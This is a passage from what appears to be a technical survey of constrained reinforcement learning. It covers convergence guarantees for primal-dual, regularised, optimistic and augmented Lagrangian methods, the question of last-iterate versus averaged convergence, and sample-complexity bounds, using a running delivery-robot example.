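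where D_t is the mean Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π_t from π*, a measure of how different their action probabilities are. The mean and the expectation are both over the states that π* visits.

Adding up the rounds cancels all the D terms except the first and last, which contribute at most log |A| if the initial policy is uniform. The log Z_t term is at most a constant times the improvement in priced value that the update brings. With a fixed price, these improvements would also cancel in the sum, and the average gap would shrink like 1/T. But the price moves by up to η₂/(1 − γ) each round, which leaves an extra error:

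average of G_t ≤ log |A|/(η₁T) + 1/((1 − γ)²T) + 2η₂/(1 − γ)³.

The last step separates reward from cost. Squaring the update for λ_t, as in the calculation for Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' method, shows that the average of λ_t(V_c(π_t) − b) is at least −η₂/(2(1 − γ)²), so the average reward gap exceeds the average of G_t by at most η₂/(2(1 − γ)²).

For the violation, let C be the upper cut-off on the price and v the average violation. Comparing λ_t with the fixed price C gives

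average reward gap + C v ≤ R,

where R contains terms of order η₂ and 1/(η₂T). This is where the occupancy measures come in. Their average over training is itself an occupancy measure, so some single policy has exactly the average reward and cost values. Since F, the best reward as a function of the budget, is concave, a policy that exceeds the budget by v can earn at most λ*v more than the optimum. The average reward gap is then at least −λ*v, so (C − λ*)v ≤ R. Because C is at least 2λ*, it follows that v ≤ 2R/C. Setting η₂ proportional to 1/√T balances the two kinds of term in R.

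*Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs* (2022) states the argument in terms of regret, the total loss compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight. Its bound on the average Lagrangian gap also allows for estimated action values, with an estimation error of ε adding ε(1 + U)/(1 − γ), where U is the largest Lagrange multiplier allowed. With γ = 0.9 and U = 50, an error of 0.01 adds 5.1, about half the largest possible discounted reward. A large U therefore makes the method much more sensitive to estimation error.

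Chen and colleagues prove a similar rate, of order log T/√T, for nearly the same updates with step sizes that shrink over time. They consider a rate better than 1/√T unlikely, because the dual function can be piecewise linear, as the robot's d(λ) is, and subgradient methods can't do better on such functions in general.

### From an average to a policy

An operator can deploy the result of such a theorem as a mixture policy, whose reward and cost equal the averages in the theorem. The robot's mixture of 60% "always slow" and 40% "always fast" from the first section meets the budget on average, but exceeds it whenever "always fast" is drawn. The average violation is zero only because the slow rounds offset the fast ones, and it would be 0.24 if only the excesses were counted.

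Chen and colleagues weight each policy in the mixture by its step size, so early policies count for more. Averaging occupancy measures converts the robot's 60–40 mixture into a single stationary policy with p = 0.4, which is optimal. The conversion is much harder in a large problem because it requires estimating how often each stored policy visits every state.

### Concave objectives and tighter budgets

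Convex CMDPs allow goals that are not expected totals. The objective is a concave function f(ν) of the occupancy measure ν, and the constraint is g(ν) ≤ 0 for a convex function g. For example, Ying and colleagues describe an agent that imitates an expert by minimising the distance between its occupancy measure and the expert's, subject to a limit on expected cost. Another agent maximises reward but has to stay close to a policy known to be safe.

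The performance difference lemma is no longer enough for the proof, since it relies on values being linear in ν. Ying and colleagues use a step towards ν* instead. Moving a fraction ε of the way gains ε times the gap, with an error of order ε² because the gradient approximates the Lagrangian only locally. Dividing by ε and averaging over T rounds leaves errors of order 1/(εT), ε and η₂/ε, and separating the violation from the reward adds one of order 1/(η₂T). With ε = T^(−1/3) and η₂ = T^(−2/3), every error is at most of order T^(−1/3), so the average gap and violation shrink at that rate.

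If f is strongly concave, meaning it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, ε can stay constant and the rate improves to T^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 then takes ten thousand rounds instead of a million. An ordinary CMDP has a linear objective, so this theorem guarantees only the slower rate for it.

The theorem also assumes that parameters and occupancy measures correspond one to one locally, with a bounded rate of change. The ordinary tabular softmax parameterization does not satisfy this assumption without modification, because adding the same number to all of a state's parameters leaves the policy unchanged.

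Since f is concave and g is convex, the averaged occupancy measure has an objective value at least as high as the average of f and a constraint value no higher than the average of g. The stationary policy with that occupancy measure is therefore at least as good in both respects as the averages in the theorem.

A pessimistic (tightened) constraint removes the average violation. Ying and colleagues replace g(ν) ≤ 0 with g(ν) + m ≤ 0, where the margin m shrinks at the same rate as the error bound. For large enough T, the margin covers the violation, and the lost reward is of the same order as before. Ding and colleagues prove the corresponding result for ordinary CMDPs, with a margin of order ε and on the order of 1/ε² rounds. The margin must be smaller than the Slater margin, or the tightened problem may have no solution. In both papers, the violation is zero when averaged over training, but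 individual policies can still exceed the budget.

### Methods with two time scales

Older primal-dual methods change the price much more slowly than the policy. Borkar's *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained Markov decision processes* (2005) is an early example, and Ding and colleagues list its guarantee as asymptotic. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, use a step size η₁(k) for the price and η₂(k) for the policy in update k, with

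Σ η₁(k) = Σ η₂(k) = ∞, Σ (η₁(k)² + η₂(k)²) < ∞, and η₁(k)/η₂(k) → 0.

Because the step sizes have infinite sums, the algorithm can move any distance, and the finite sum of their squares makes the sampling noise die out. The ratio of the Lagrange multiplier's step size to the policy's goes to zero, so the multiplier is almost constant on the timescale of the policy updates, and the policy has nearly settled by the time the multiplier changes noticeably.

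Under these conditions and standard stability assumptions, Tessler and colleagues prove that the policy and the multiplier λ converge with probability one to a fixed point that is a local optimum. This result is stronger in one respect than a theorem about averages, because it applies to the final policy. However, the usual theory behind such results assumes that the policy reached for a given λ varies smoothly with λ. The delivery robot example violates this assumption, because its best policy jumps from "always fast" to "always slow" at λ = 1.

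The theorem also gives no convergence rate, and some step-size schedules it covers are too slow to be practical. Suppose η₁(k) = 1/k and the cost stays 0.5 above the budget. After a million updates, a Lagrange multiplier that started at zero has risen only to about 7, and reaching 100 would take more than 10⁸⁶ updates.

The feasibility guarantee also assumes that every local minimum of the expected cost is within the budget. If the Lagrange multiplier keeps rising, the algorithm ends up mostly reducing cost, and it could stop at a local minimum that still exceeds the budget. Tessler and colleagues give the example of a robot with a limit on average motor torque, for which using no torque at all is feasible. This is less reassuring for a drone, which crashes if its motors are switched off. With a discounted cost and a policy table that meets Ying and colleagues' condition, hidden convexity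 makes every local minimum global, so the assumption holds whenever the problem is feasible. In general, the theorem doesn't limit how much reward the fixed point loses.

In the experiments, six simulated robots had to keep average torque below 25%. With an adaptive penalty, three finished below the limit and three slightly above it, at 25.2%, 26% and 26.7%. The adaptive penalty's advantage is clearer when compared with fixed penalties. A fixed weight of 0.1 reduced one robot's torque to 13.6%, far below the limit, but left another's at 28.5%.

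*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses three time scales, with the value estimates changing fastest, then the policy, then the multiplier. It proves that the algorithm converges with probability one to a locally optimal policy for a different type of constraint. This proof too relies on the asymptotic theory of stochastic approximation.

Dual descent is the extreme case of the separation, because it nearly solves for the best policy before each multiplier update. Paternain and colleagues show that if the solver always comes within β of the best Lagrangian value, the dual value d(λ) approaches the constrained optimum to within the sum of β, the policy class's approximation error and a term proportional to the step size. The number of updates needed is inversely proportional to the further error allowed beyond that sum. The guarantee covers only the value. For the robot,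 the method would find that the best reward is about 0.4, but it would produce only policies that always go fast or always go slow.

### Methods without a running multiplier

Constrained policy optimization imposes the constraint directly at every step, so no price carries over from one step to the next. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, choose the next policy π by maximising the mean of A_r over states visited by the current policy π_k and actions chosen by π, subject to

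V_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ b, and a mean KL divergence between π and π_k of at most δ.

The left-hand side of the first condition estimates the new policy's cost. It is only an estimate because it uses the states that the old policy visits. The second condition, called a trust region, limits how far the two policies can differ and therefore how wrong the estimate can be. Achiam and colleagues prove that

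V_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ b + √(2δ) γ α / (1 − γ)²,

where α is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's mean cost advantage. Unlike the averages above, this bound applies to every policy produced in training. A similar bound limits how much reward a step can lose.

For long horizons the bound is usually too loose to be informative. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and α = 0.1, it allows an excess of 140, although the total cost cannot exceed 100. With the same γ and α, limiting the excess to 0.1 would require δ to be about 5 × 10⁻⁹. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which extends the method to limit the spread of costs as well as their mean, reports the same weakness in its own bound and notes that both analyses leave out errors in estimating advantages and costs.

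For the delivery robot, γ is 0, so the cost estimate is exact. Starting from "mostly slow", the method raises p to 0.4 and stays there. Achiam and colleagues do not prove that their method reaches the optimum in general. They describe a more cautious update that never loses reward or breaks the constraint if it starts from a feasible policy, but its steps are very small when γ is close to 1. Even a method that improves at every step may not reach the optimum, because the improvements can shrink too quickly. Ding and colleagues suggest that their analysis points to convergence, since small trust-region steps resemble natural gradient steps, but they do not prove this.

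Xu, Liang and Lan (2021) proved a global guarantee for constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO). Ying and colleagues describe its rate as similar to the T^(−1/2) rate of the natural policy gradient primal-dual method. According to Ding and colleagues, CRPO takes a step to increase reward if the current cost is within the budget plus a tolerance h, and otherwise takes one to reduce cost.

A version with exact values and natural gradient steps shows why this can work. With steps proportional to 1/√T, an argument like the one above gives a constant K such that

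Σ_reward rounds (V_r(π*) − V_r(π_t)) + Σ_cost rounds (V_c(π_t) − V_c(π*)) ≤ K√T.

Let h = 2K/√T and let N be the number of reward rounds. A cost round happens only when V_c(π_t) is above b + h, and V_c(π*) is at most b, so each cost round adds more than h to the second sum. The reward gaps therefore add up to at most K√T − (T − N)h, which equals Nh − K√T. N cannot be zero, because the reward gaps would then add up to zero, which is greater than −K√T. Dividing by N shows that the average optimality gap over the reward rounds is less than h.

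Every policy in those rounds also has a cost of at most b + h, so an operator who draws one at random could still get a policy with a poor reward, but not one that exceeds the budget by more than h. For the robot with h = 0.05 and small steps, p climbs to about 0.45 and stays near it, and the operator never draws "always fast". The argument doesn't need the Slater condition or a cap on the Lagrange multiplier, so it also covers a budget of zero, with a violation of up to h. The main difficulty is choosing h. If h is too small for the number of rounds, the algorithm may use all of them to reduce cost. Ding and colleagues note that the theory depends on relaxing the constraint carefully.

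## Does the final policy converge, or only the average?

With the standard primal-dual updates, the average over training converges but the final policy generally does not. Fairly small changes to the updates can make the final policy converge too. Researchers have proved this for methods that add entropy to the reward, step from a predicted point, or penalise the square of the violation. The guarantees differ mainly in how many updates the methods need and in whether runs must be able to start in every state.

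### Why the updates circle

In the previous section, the delivery robot's policies swung back and forth, although the optimum is p = 0.4 with λ = 1. Each round, the natural policy gradient primal-dual method changes the robot's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by η₁(1 − λ) and λ by η₂(p − 0.4).

When λ rises above 1, p starts to fall, but it is still far above 0.4, so λ keeps rising. By the time p is back at 0.4, λ is well above 1, so p keeps falling. The same overshoot then happens in the other direction.

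To see whether the overshoot dies out, measure the distance from the solution by

D = KL(0.4, p)/η₁ + (λ − 1)²/(2η₂),

where KL(0.4, p) is the KL divergence between going fast with probability 0.4 and with probability p. To first order, the policy update changes D by (p − 0.4)(1 − λ) and the price update changes it by (p − 0.4)(λ − 1). These cancel exactly. The second-order terms that remain are never negative, so D cannot fall unless λ hits one of its cut-offs. With small steps the pair (p, λ) therefore travels around the solution in a nearly closed loop, and with larger steps it spirals outwards.

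The loop also explains why p averages 0.4. Since λ changes by η₂(p − 0.4) each round and returns to its old value after a full loop, the differences p − 0.4 must add up to zero.

### Entropy leaves only one correct price

An entropy bonus removes the tie at λ = 1 that causes the jump from "always fast" to "always slow". The entropy of a policy in a state is −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), which is highest when all actions are equally likely. If the bonus has weight τ, the robot maximises (1 − λ)p plus τ times the entropy. Setting the derivative to zero gives

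log(p/(1 − p)) = (1 − λ)/τ, or p = 1/(1 + e^{−(1−λ)/τ}).

This is the logistic function of (1 − λ)/τ, so p now falls smoothly as λ rises. A budget of 0.4 requires log-odds of log(0.4/0.6) = −0.405, which only λ = 1 + 0.405τ produces. An ordinary learning algorithm that solves the problem with this λ returns the right policy without any mixing.

A large bonus weight τ distorts the problem, since it can reduce reward value by up to τ log |A|/(1 − γ), where |A| is the number of actions. But a small τ makes the policy very sensitive to λ. With τ = 0.1, an error of 0.01 in λ moves the robot's p by about 0.024. With τ = 0.01, the same error moves p to about 0.20 or 0.64, depending on the error's sign. Much of the difference between the convergence rates below comes from how accurately each method must find λ when τ is small.

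### Regularising the price as well

Ding and colleagues regularise both sides of the Lagrangian:

L_τ(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ(V_c(π) − b) + τ(H(π) + λ²/2),

where H(π) is the expected discounted total of the entropies. The policy maximises L_τ and the multiplier minimises it, so the λ² term pulls the multiplier towards zero. Up to rescaling and cut-offs, the updates are

π_{t+1}(a | s) ∝ π_t(a | s)^{1−ητ} exp( η Q_t(s, a) ),

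λ_{t+1} = (1 − ητ) λ_t + η (V_c(π_t) − b),

where Q_t(s, a) is the priced value of taking action a, including the entropy bonuses at later steps. The algorithm also keeps every action's probability above a small floor, so that the logarithms stay bounded. The factors 1 − ητ work like friction. Each round discards a little of the accumulated push, which is enough to turn the loop into an inward spiral.

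The proof uses nearly the same distance as D above. Let Φ_t be the KL divergence between the regularised solution and π_t, averaged over the states that the solution visits and divided by 1 − γ, plus half the squared error in the price. Then

Φ_{t+1} ≤ e^{−ητt} Φ₁ + C²η/τ

for a constant C that depends on γ, the Slater margin and the probability floor. The first term vanishes, and the second is a floor caused by the fixed step size. Errors in reward and cost are of order √Φ, so an error of ε needs η/τ to be of order ε². Ding and colleagues take τ of order ε² and η of order ε⁴, and the number of rounds is then of order 1/(ητ) = 1/ε⁶, times a factor of log²(1/ε). For ε = 0.01 this is 10¹² rounds before constants, compared with 10⁴ for the guarantee about averages.

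Regularising the multiplier λ also shifts the solution. For the robot, λ stops changing when p − 0.4 = τλ, so with τ = 0.01 the final policy has p of about 0.41, which is about 0.01 over the budget.

### Stepping from a predicted point

The second method of Ding and colleagues leaves the Lagrangian unchanged and uses optimistic updates. It keeps two versions of each variable, a prediction (π_t, λ_t) and a base point (π̂_t, λ̂_t):

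λ_t = λ̂_t + η (V_c(π_{t−1}) − b),

λ̂_{t+1} = λ̂_t + η (V_c(π_t) − b),

with λ cut off to its permitted range. The policy follows the same pattern. In each state, the algorithm adds η times the priced action values to the base probabilities and then moves to the nearest valid probability distribution. The base point therefore moves according to conditions at the predicted point, which anticipates the turn that an ordinary update would miss.

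The effect is easiest to see if the prediction uses a fresh gradient. In the robot example, let x = p − 0.4 and y = λ − 1. A plain gradient step in p and λ moves (x, y) to (x − ηy, y + ηx), which multiplies the squared distance x² + y² by 1 + η². If the algorithm instead treats this new point as a prediction, computes the gradient there and applies it from the original point, the squared distance is multiplied by 1 − η² + η⁴. With η = 0.1, it shrinks by about 1% per round instead of growing by 1%. Ding and colleagues reuse the gradient from the previous prediction, so their method needs only one new gradient per round.

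The robot is a simple case because its Lagrangian is linear in both p and λ, and optimisation theorists already knew that optimistic updates converge in such games. With several states, the Lagrangian is not linear in the policy. Proofs for two-player Markov games treat each state as a separate game to avoid this difficulty, but that requires a policy that is optimal from every state, which a CMDP may not have. Ding and colleagues instead weight the error in each state by how often the optimal policy visits it.

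They prove that the squared distance from the set of solutions shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + C per round, and that an error of ε takes on the order of log²(1/ε) rounds. The proof assumes that every state has a positive starting probability and that all optimal policies visit the states equally often. Researchers call this kind of convergence linear, and on paper it is far better than 1/ε⁶. However, C can be extremely small. Unless the horizon is very short, it equals

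7η²(1 − γ)² M² ρ_min / (6κ)², with M = c ρ_min / ( 2√(|S||A|) (1 + 1/((1 − γ)ξ)) ),

where ρ_min is the smallest starting probability, |S| is the number of states and c is a further constant that depends on the problem. The factor κ is the largest ratio, over policies and states, between the share of time spent in a state and the probability of starting there, divided by 1 − γ.

With ten equally likely starting states, two actions, γ = 0.9, a Slater margin of 1 and a largest ratio of 10, the theorem requires η to be at most 0.00005. Even with c = 1, C is about 5 × 10⁻²³, so halving the bound would take more than 10²² rounds. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* objects that such problem-specific constants can be unbounded.

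The method does much better in simulation. Ding and colleagues ran it with step sizes η of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and the distance to the optimal policy fell exponentially in all three cases, fastest with 0.2. The theorem does not cover the run with 0.2, because it requires η to be at most (1 − γ)³/(4|A|), which is no more than 0.125 when there are two or more actions.

In a separate comparison, they gave four methods the same step size of 0.1 and a uniform starting distribution. The unregularised natural gradient method kept oscillating and ended with a policy that violated the constraint. The regularised method, with τ = 0.08, oscillated at first and then settled at a slightly lower reward than the optimistic method, which hardly oscillated. Both final policies satisfied the constraint. A PID Lagrangian method, which uses control theory to set the Lagrange multiplier, was also stable but earned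 much less reward.

### Penalising the square of the violation

*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, from May 2026, adapts a classical technique from constrained optimisation. In cost form, its objective for one constraint is

V_r(π) − (β/2) max{ V_c(π) − b + λ/β, 0 }² + λ²/(2β),

where β > 0 is a penalty weight. Unless the cost is below the budget by more than λ/β, this equals the ordinary Lagrangian minus (β/2)(V_c(π) − b)². The algorithm nearly maximises the objective over policies and then updates the price:

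λ_{t+1} = λ_t + (β/2) max{ V_c(π_{t+1}) − b, −λ_t/β }.

The second term in the maximum prevents the Lagrange multiplier from falling by more than half in one round, even if the policy is far below the budget.

The squared term breaks the robot's tie. For a given λ, the best policy is p = 0.4 + (1 − λ)/β, as long as this lies between 0 and 1. Substituting it into the update for λ gives 1 − λ_{t+1} = (1 − λ_t)/2, so the error in λ halves every round for any β. With β = 10 and a starting λ of 0, p is 0.5, then 0.45, then 0.425, and after ten rounds it exceeds 0.4 by about 0.0002. The policy doesn't oscillate, although it is slightly over budget in every round. In larger problems, policies can still tie when the penalty is active, but only if they have the same reward and cost values, so it doesn't matter which one the algorithm returns.

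The disadvantage is that each round is no longer an ordinary Markov decision problem, because the weight on the cost is effectively λ + β(V_c(π) − b), which changes with the policy. The Bellman equation therefore does not apply. The paper uses projected Q-ascent, which adds a multiple of the current action values to the action probabilities and moves to the nearest valid distribution. After k such steps, the error is of order 1/k.

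The final policy is ε-optimal after on the order of 1/ε² updates to the Lagrange multiplier, provided that the error in solving round t's problem is of order 1/t². Reaching that accuracy takes about t² policy updates in round t. Over T rounds, the total is of order T³ policy updates, which is of order 1/ε⁶ when T = 1/ε².

The proof also assumes coverage, meaning that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. The error bound for projected Q-ascent contains the factor 1/ρ_min², where ρ_min is the smallest of these probabilities. This factor is 100 if ρ_min is 0.1 and a million if it is 0.001. The paper lists this dependence as a main limitation.

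Coverage is a stronger assumption for CMDPs than it might seem. A delivery robot probably starts every run at the same depot. Training it from random locations would satisfy the assumption, but the optimal policy of a CMDP can depend on where runs start, so the trained policy could exceed the budget when every run starts at the depot.

### Dual descent without coverage

*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, from October 2026, proves convergence of the final policy without the coverage assumption. It starts from dual descent on the entropy-regularised problem. Let

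d_τ(λ) = max_π { V_r(π) + τH(π) − λ(V_c(π) − b) }.

For the robot, d_τ(λ) = 0.4λ + τ log(1 + e^{(1−λ)/τ}), which is the earlier graph of d(λ) with its corner at λ = 1 rounded off. Each λ has only one best policy π_λ, so d_τ has a slope everywhere, equal to b − V_c(π_λ). To estimate the slope at λ, the algorithm only has to solve the unconstrained problem for that λ and measure the cost of π_λ.

Each round runs K entropy-regularised natural gradient steps at the current price and then sets

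λ_{t+1} = (1 − βμ) λ_t + β (V_c(π_t) − b),

again with cut-offs, where β is now the step size and μ ≥ 0 is the weight of a quadratic term on the price. After T rounds, the algorithm solves the problem once more at the final price, or at the average price if μ = 0, and returns the resulting policy. "Last iterate" thus has a slightly different meaning here. The deployed policy comes from a final solve at a single price, whereas Ding and colleagues prove that the whole running sequence settles down. An operator who only needs one good policy at the end may not mind the difference.

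The proof needs no coverage assumption because it bounds changes in the policy uniformly over states, including those that runs rarely or never reach. It therefore never has to divide by a starting probability. With one constraint, changing the multiplier λ by Δ changes the optimal action values by at most Δ/(1 − γ), and so changes the log-probability of any action by at most 2Δ/(τ(1 − γ)). This bound implies that the slope of d_τ changes by at most a constant times 1/τ per unit of λ.

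For inexact solutions, the proof uses the fact that a policy's shortfall in the regularised problem equals τ/(1 − γ) times its KL divergence from the best policy, averaged over the states that the policy itself visits. Those states determine its cost, so a small shortfall guarantees an accurate estimate of the slope.

Without the quadratic term in the multiplier λ, the method needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ policy updates, ignoring logarithms. The entropy bonus must not lower the reward by more than about ε, so its weight τ is of order ε. If d_τ(λ) is within Δ of its minimum, the constraint violation is at most of order √(Δ/τ), so Δ must be of order ε³ to guarantee a violation of order ε. After T steps of gradient descent with step size β, Δ is of order 1/(βT). The curvature of d_τ limits β to order τ, so T must be of order 1/ε⁴.

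A quadratic term with μ of order ε reduces this to 1/ε². The violation is then at most of order |λ − λ*|/τ + μ, where λ* is the regularised optimum, so λ must be within ε² of λ*. The distance |λ − λ*| shrinks exponentially at a rate of βμ, which is of order ε², so 1/ε² rounds suffice, up to a logarithmic factor. Each round needs only about log(1/ε) policy updates. Apart from logarithms, this matches the order of the guarantee for averages in the previous section, so in this setting obtaining a single deployable policy takes little extra computation.

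### One policy update per price update

Solving a problem for every value of the Lagrange multiplier is inconvenient because the designer has to decide how accurate each solution should be. The same paper therefore analyses K = 1, where one policy update follows each multiplier update and the algorithm is an ordinary regularised primal-dual method.

The argument is that the policy can track a slowly moving target. Let E_t measure how far π_t is from the best policy at the current price. With K policy updates per round and one constraint,

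E_{t+1} ≤ ((1 + γ)/2) γ^{K−1} ( E_t + 2|λ_{t+1} − λ_t|/(1 − γ)² ).

If γ = 0.9 and K = 1, each round removes at least 5% of the tracking error and then adds an error proportional to the change in λ. The tracking error settles at no more than 3,800 times the largest per-round change in λ, so changing λ slowly keeps it small. The proof needs a step size β of order ε⁴, which gives 1/ε⁵ updates in total.

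A better starting policy improves this rate. Once the policy is close to its target, a full-size natural gradient step roughly squares the error in the log-probabilities, as Newton's method does near a solution. If the algorithm first solves the problem at the initial price accurately, the policy remains close enough for this to apply in every later round. The total is then of order

1/ε^{2 + 3/2^K}.

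One update per round gives 1/ε^{3.5}, two give 1/ε^{2.75} and three give about 1/ε^{2.4}. As the number of updates per round, K, grows, the exponent approaches 2, which is the exponent for dual descent. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, a second update per round reduces the total from 10 million to about 630,000. Most of the benefit of solving each problem fully therefore comes from the first few updates.

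The hidden constants are again large. For K = 1, γ = 0.9 and one constraint, the proof's induction requires β below about τ/7,200. With τ = 0.01 this limit is 0.0000014, so λ would need about 700,000 rounds to rise from 0 to 1 even if the cost stayed one unit above the budget.

### What the rates count

All these rates count policy-gradient evaluations or equivalent policy updates. The main theorems assume that each one is exact, which requires knowing the transition probabilities. A designer who knows them could solve the linear programme instead if the problem is small enough to list all its states. The theorems are mainly useful as a basis for methods that estimate gradients, and the next section covers how much data those methods need.

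The table includes five results by other groups, as *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* reports them. Ying, Ding and Lavaei (2022) used an accelerated form of dual descent, and Gladin and colleagues (2023) used a cutting-plane method, which repeatedly narrows the range of possible Lagrange multipliers. Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) developed an optimistic method called ReLOAD. Müller and colleagues (2024) and Montenegro and colleagues (2024) analysed regularised primal-dual methods. All rates omit logarithmic factors unless the rate is itself logarithmic.

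| Method | Rate | Coverage needed? | Main caveats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ying, Ding and Lavaei | 1/ε²; log(1/ε) for one constraint | Yes | Nested loops |
| Gladin and colleagues | log(1/ε) | Yes | Nested loops; only for very small ε |
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | 1/ε⁶ | Sources disagree | Floor on action probabilities |
| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | log²(1/ε) | Yes | Unique optimal state visits; constants may be unbounded |
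| Moskovitz and colleagues | None given | No | No speed guarantee |
| Müller and colleagues | 1/ε¹⁰ | No | Fixed-length problems only |
| Montenegro and colleagues | 1/ε² | Yes | Constants may be unbounded |
| Augmented Lagrangian, May 2026 | 1/ε⁶ | Yes | Nested loops |
| Dual descent, October 2026 | 1/ε² | No | Nested loops |
| Single loop, October 2026 | 1/ε⁵ | No | Very small price steps |
| Single loop with accurate start, October 2026 | 1/ε^{3.5} | No | Very small price steps |

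Some of these entries differ between papers. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* lists the regularised method of Ding and colleagues as requiring coverage and handling only one constraint. Ding and colleagues assume only the Slater condition, state that the method does not need an exploratory starting distribution, and expect their theory to extend readily to several constraints. They also give slightly slower rates for two of the older methods, log²(1/ε) for Ying, Ding and Lavaei and log³(1/ε) for Gladin and colleagues.

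If Ding and colleagues are right about coverage, the October paper's method was not the first single-loop method for discounted problems to do without it, but its exponent of 3.5 is still much better than 6. The paper describes its method as the fastest single-loop one without coverage, and the table supports that. But all the rates are upper bounds, so a worse exponent may reflect a weaker proof rather than a slower algorithm.

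### What the experiments tested

*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* first compares its single-loop method with the older, unregularised natural gradient method on a problem like the delivery robot's, with a budget of 0.3. Over 1,000 rounds, the natural gradient method's policies oscillated, while those of the single-loop method, run with β = τ = μ = 0.01, settled.

The multiplier λ stops changing when p = 0.3 + 0.01λ, which puts the final policy at about 0.31, so a small violation should remain. With a larger step size of β = 0.1 and the same τ, each update to λ near the solution would overshoot by more than the error it was correcting, and the oscillation would return.

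This example has only one decision, so there are no later values to estimate, and one full-size policy update gives the exact best policy for the current Lagrange multiplier. The example therefore does not test whether one update can track a changing multiplier.

The paper's two larger tests do involve tracking. Constrained Cliff World has 21 states and four actions. The agent earns a reward of 1 at the goal and, in cost form, incurs a cost of 1 both at the goal and when it falls into a chasm. Constrained Deep Sea Treasure has 25 states, two actions and γ = 0.9. Hitting either of its two landmines incurs a cost of 1, and the budget is only 0.01.

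The new method ran 50 preliminary updates, 950 rounds with one policy update each, and 50 final updates, with τ = μ = 0.0001. It was compared with the regularised method of Ding and colleagues, the method of Müller and colleagues, the augmented Lagrangian method, ReLOAD, and accelerated dual descent. Each of these had about 1,000 policy updates. For every method, a grid search selected the settings with the smallest optimality gap among those whose final violation was at most 0.001. The new method approached zero gap and zero violation fastest, without oscillating.

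These results are encouraging, but they barely test the theorems. Both tasks used a uniform starting distribution, which ensures coverage, so the experiments do not show what happens without it. The smallest step size tried for the Lagrange multiplier was 0.0001, equal to τ, but the proof would require one thousands of times smaller in the treasure task. The method seems to work far outside the range where it has been proved to, at least on problems with about twenty states.

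The May paper had compared several of the same methods on Cliff World with the same selection rule. The augmented Lagrangian, dual descent, and the regularised method of Ding and colleagues all converged without noticeable oscillation. ReLOAD oscillated rapidly before converging, and the method of Müller and colleagues did not reach the optimal policy.

### Making the last policy feasible

Tightening the constraint, which removed the average violation in the previous section, can also make the final policy feasible. Ding and colleagues replace b with b − δ and prove that, for small enough ε and for both of their methods, some δ gives a final policy with no violation and an optimality gap of at most ε.

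For the robot, setting the target at 0.385 with both regularisation weights at 0.01 gives p of about 0.395. This target offsets the upward shift caused by regularising the Lagrange multiplier, and the reward is only 0.005 below the optimum.

The price of tightening depends on the Slater margin ξ. Because the best reward is a concave function of the budget, tightening by δ, for δ up to ξ, loses at most

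(δ/ξ) (V_r(π*) − V_r(π̄)).

In the treasure task, ξ is 0.01 if π̄ never hits a landmine. The tolerance in the experiments, a δ of 0.001, would then reduce the reward by at most a tenth of the difference in reward between π* and π̄, while a δ of 0.01 could reduce it by the full difference. A stricter budget therefore requires a more accurate algorithm.

This approach fails when the budget is zero and costs cannot be negative, because no policy can meet a tighter budget. Entropy adds a further problem because it gives every action a positive probability at any finite λ. With τ = 0.01 and λ = 1.1, the robot would still go fast about once in 22,000 deliveries, and raising λ would only make such deliveries rarer.

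## How much data is needed, and how often is the constraint broken during learning?

Finding a policy that may slightly exceed its budget takes about as much data as solving the same problem without a constraint. Finding one that stays within the budget takes more data, and the amount grows as the Slater margin shrinks. Some algorithms keep the total violation during learning nearly constant however long learning lasts, but no algorithm can guarantee a safe first episode unless it starts with some knowledge of which behaviour is safe.

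The rates in the previous section count exact policy updates, which require the transition probabilities. In practice, the agent has to estimate these probabilities from samples. It may have a generative model, which *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) defines as an oracle that returns an independent sample of the next state for any state and action. Otherwise, it has to learn online by acting in the environment. Violating the constraint during learning can cause harm only in the online setting, because violations with a generative model are simulated.

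### Samples needed to find a good policy

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, distinguish between relaxed and strict feasibility. Both require the returned policy to have an optimality gap of at most ε. Relaxed feasibility allows a cost of up to b + ε, while strict feasibility limits the cost to b. In both cases, the gap and cost requirements must hold together with high probability over the samples.

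Their algorithm draws the same number of samples for each state-action pair, estimates the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies and solves the estimated CMDP by dual descent. It loosens the budget slightly in the relaxed case and tightens it in the strict case to cover the estimation error. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total number of samples is

relaxed: |S||A| / ((1 − γ)³ ε²),

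strict: |S||A| / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε² ξ²),

where ξ is the largest Slater margin that any policy achieves. The relaxed bound matches the known lower bound for ordinary Markov decision processes. Vaswani and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form as the strict one, so in the worst case no algorithm can do much better.

With 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the relaxed bound is 2 million samples. The strict bound is 200 million for a margin of 1 and 20 billion for a margin of 0.1.

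The algorithm evaluates its policies on the same data it used to choose them, which complicates the proof. Vaswani and colleagues handle this by restricting the multiplier to a grid and adding small random amounts to the rewards, so that each multiplier on the grid almost certainly has a single best policy. The algorithm still has to return a mixture policy, so even under strict feasibility the guarantee holds on average over the random draw of a policy.

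### Why strict feasibility depends on the margin

With N samples per state-action pair, the estimated values are off by about 1/√((1 − γ)³N). To be sure of staying within the true budget, the algorithm must tighten the budget by an amount Δ of roughly this size. The optimal multiplier is the reward lost per unit of tightening, and it can be as large as 1/((1 − γ)ξ). Keeping the loss below ε therefore requires Δ to be at most (1 − γ)ξε, and solving for N gives the strict bound. For the lower bound, Vaswani and colleagues construct problems in which an error of this size makes the optimal policy look infeasible and lowers the reward by about ε.

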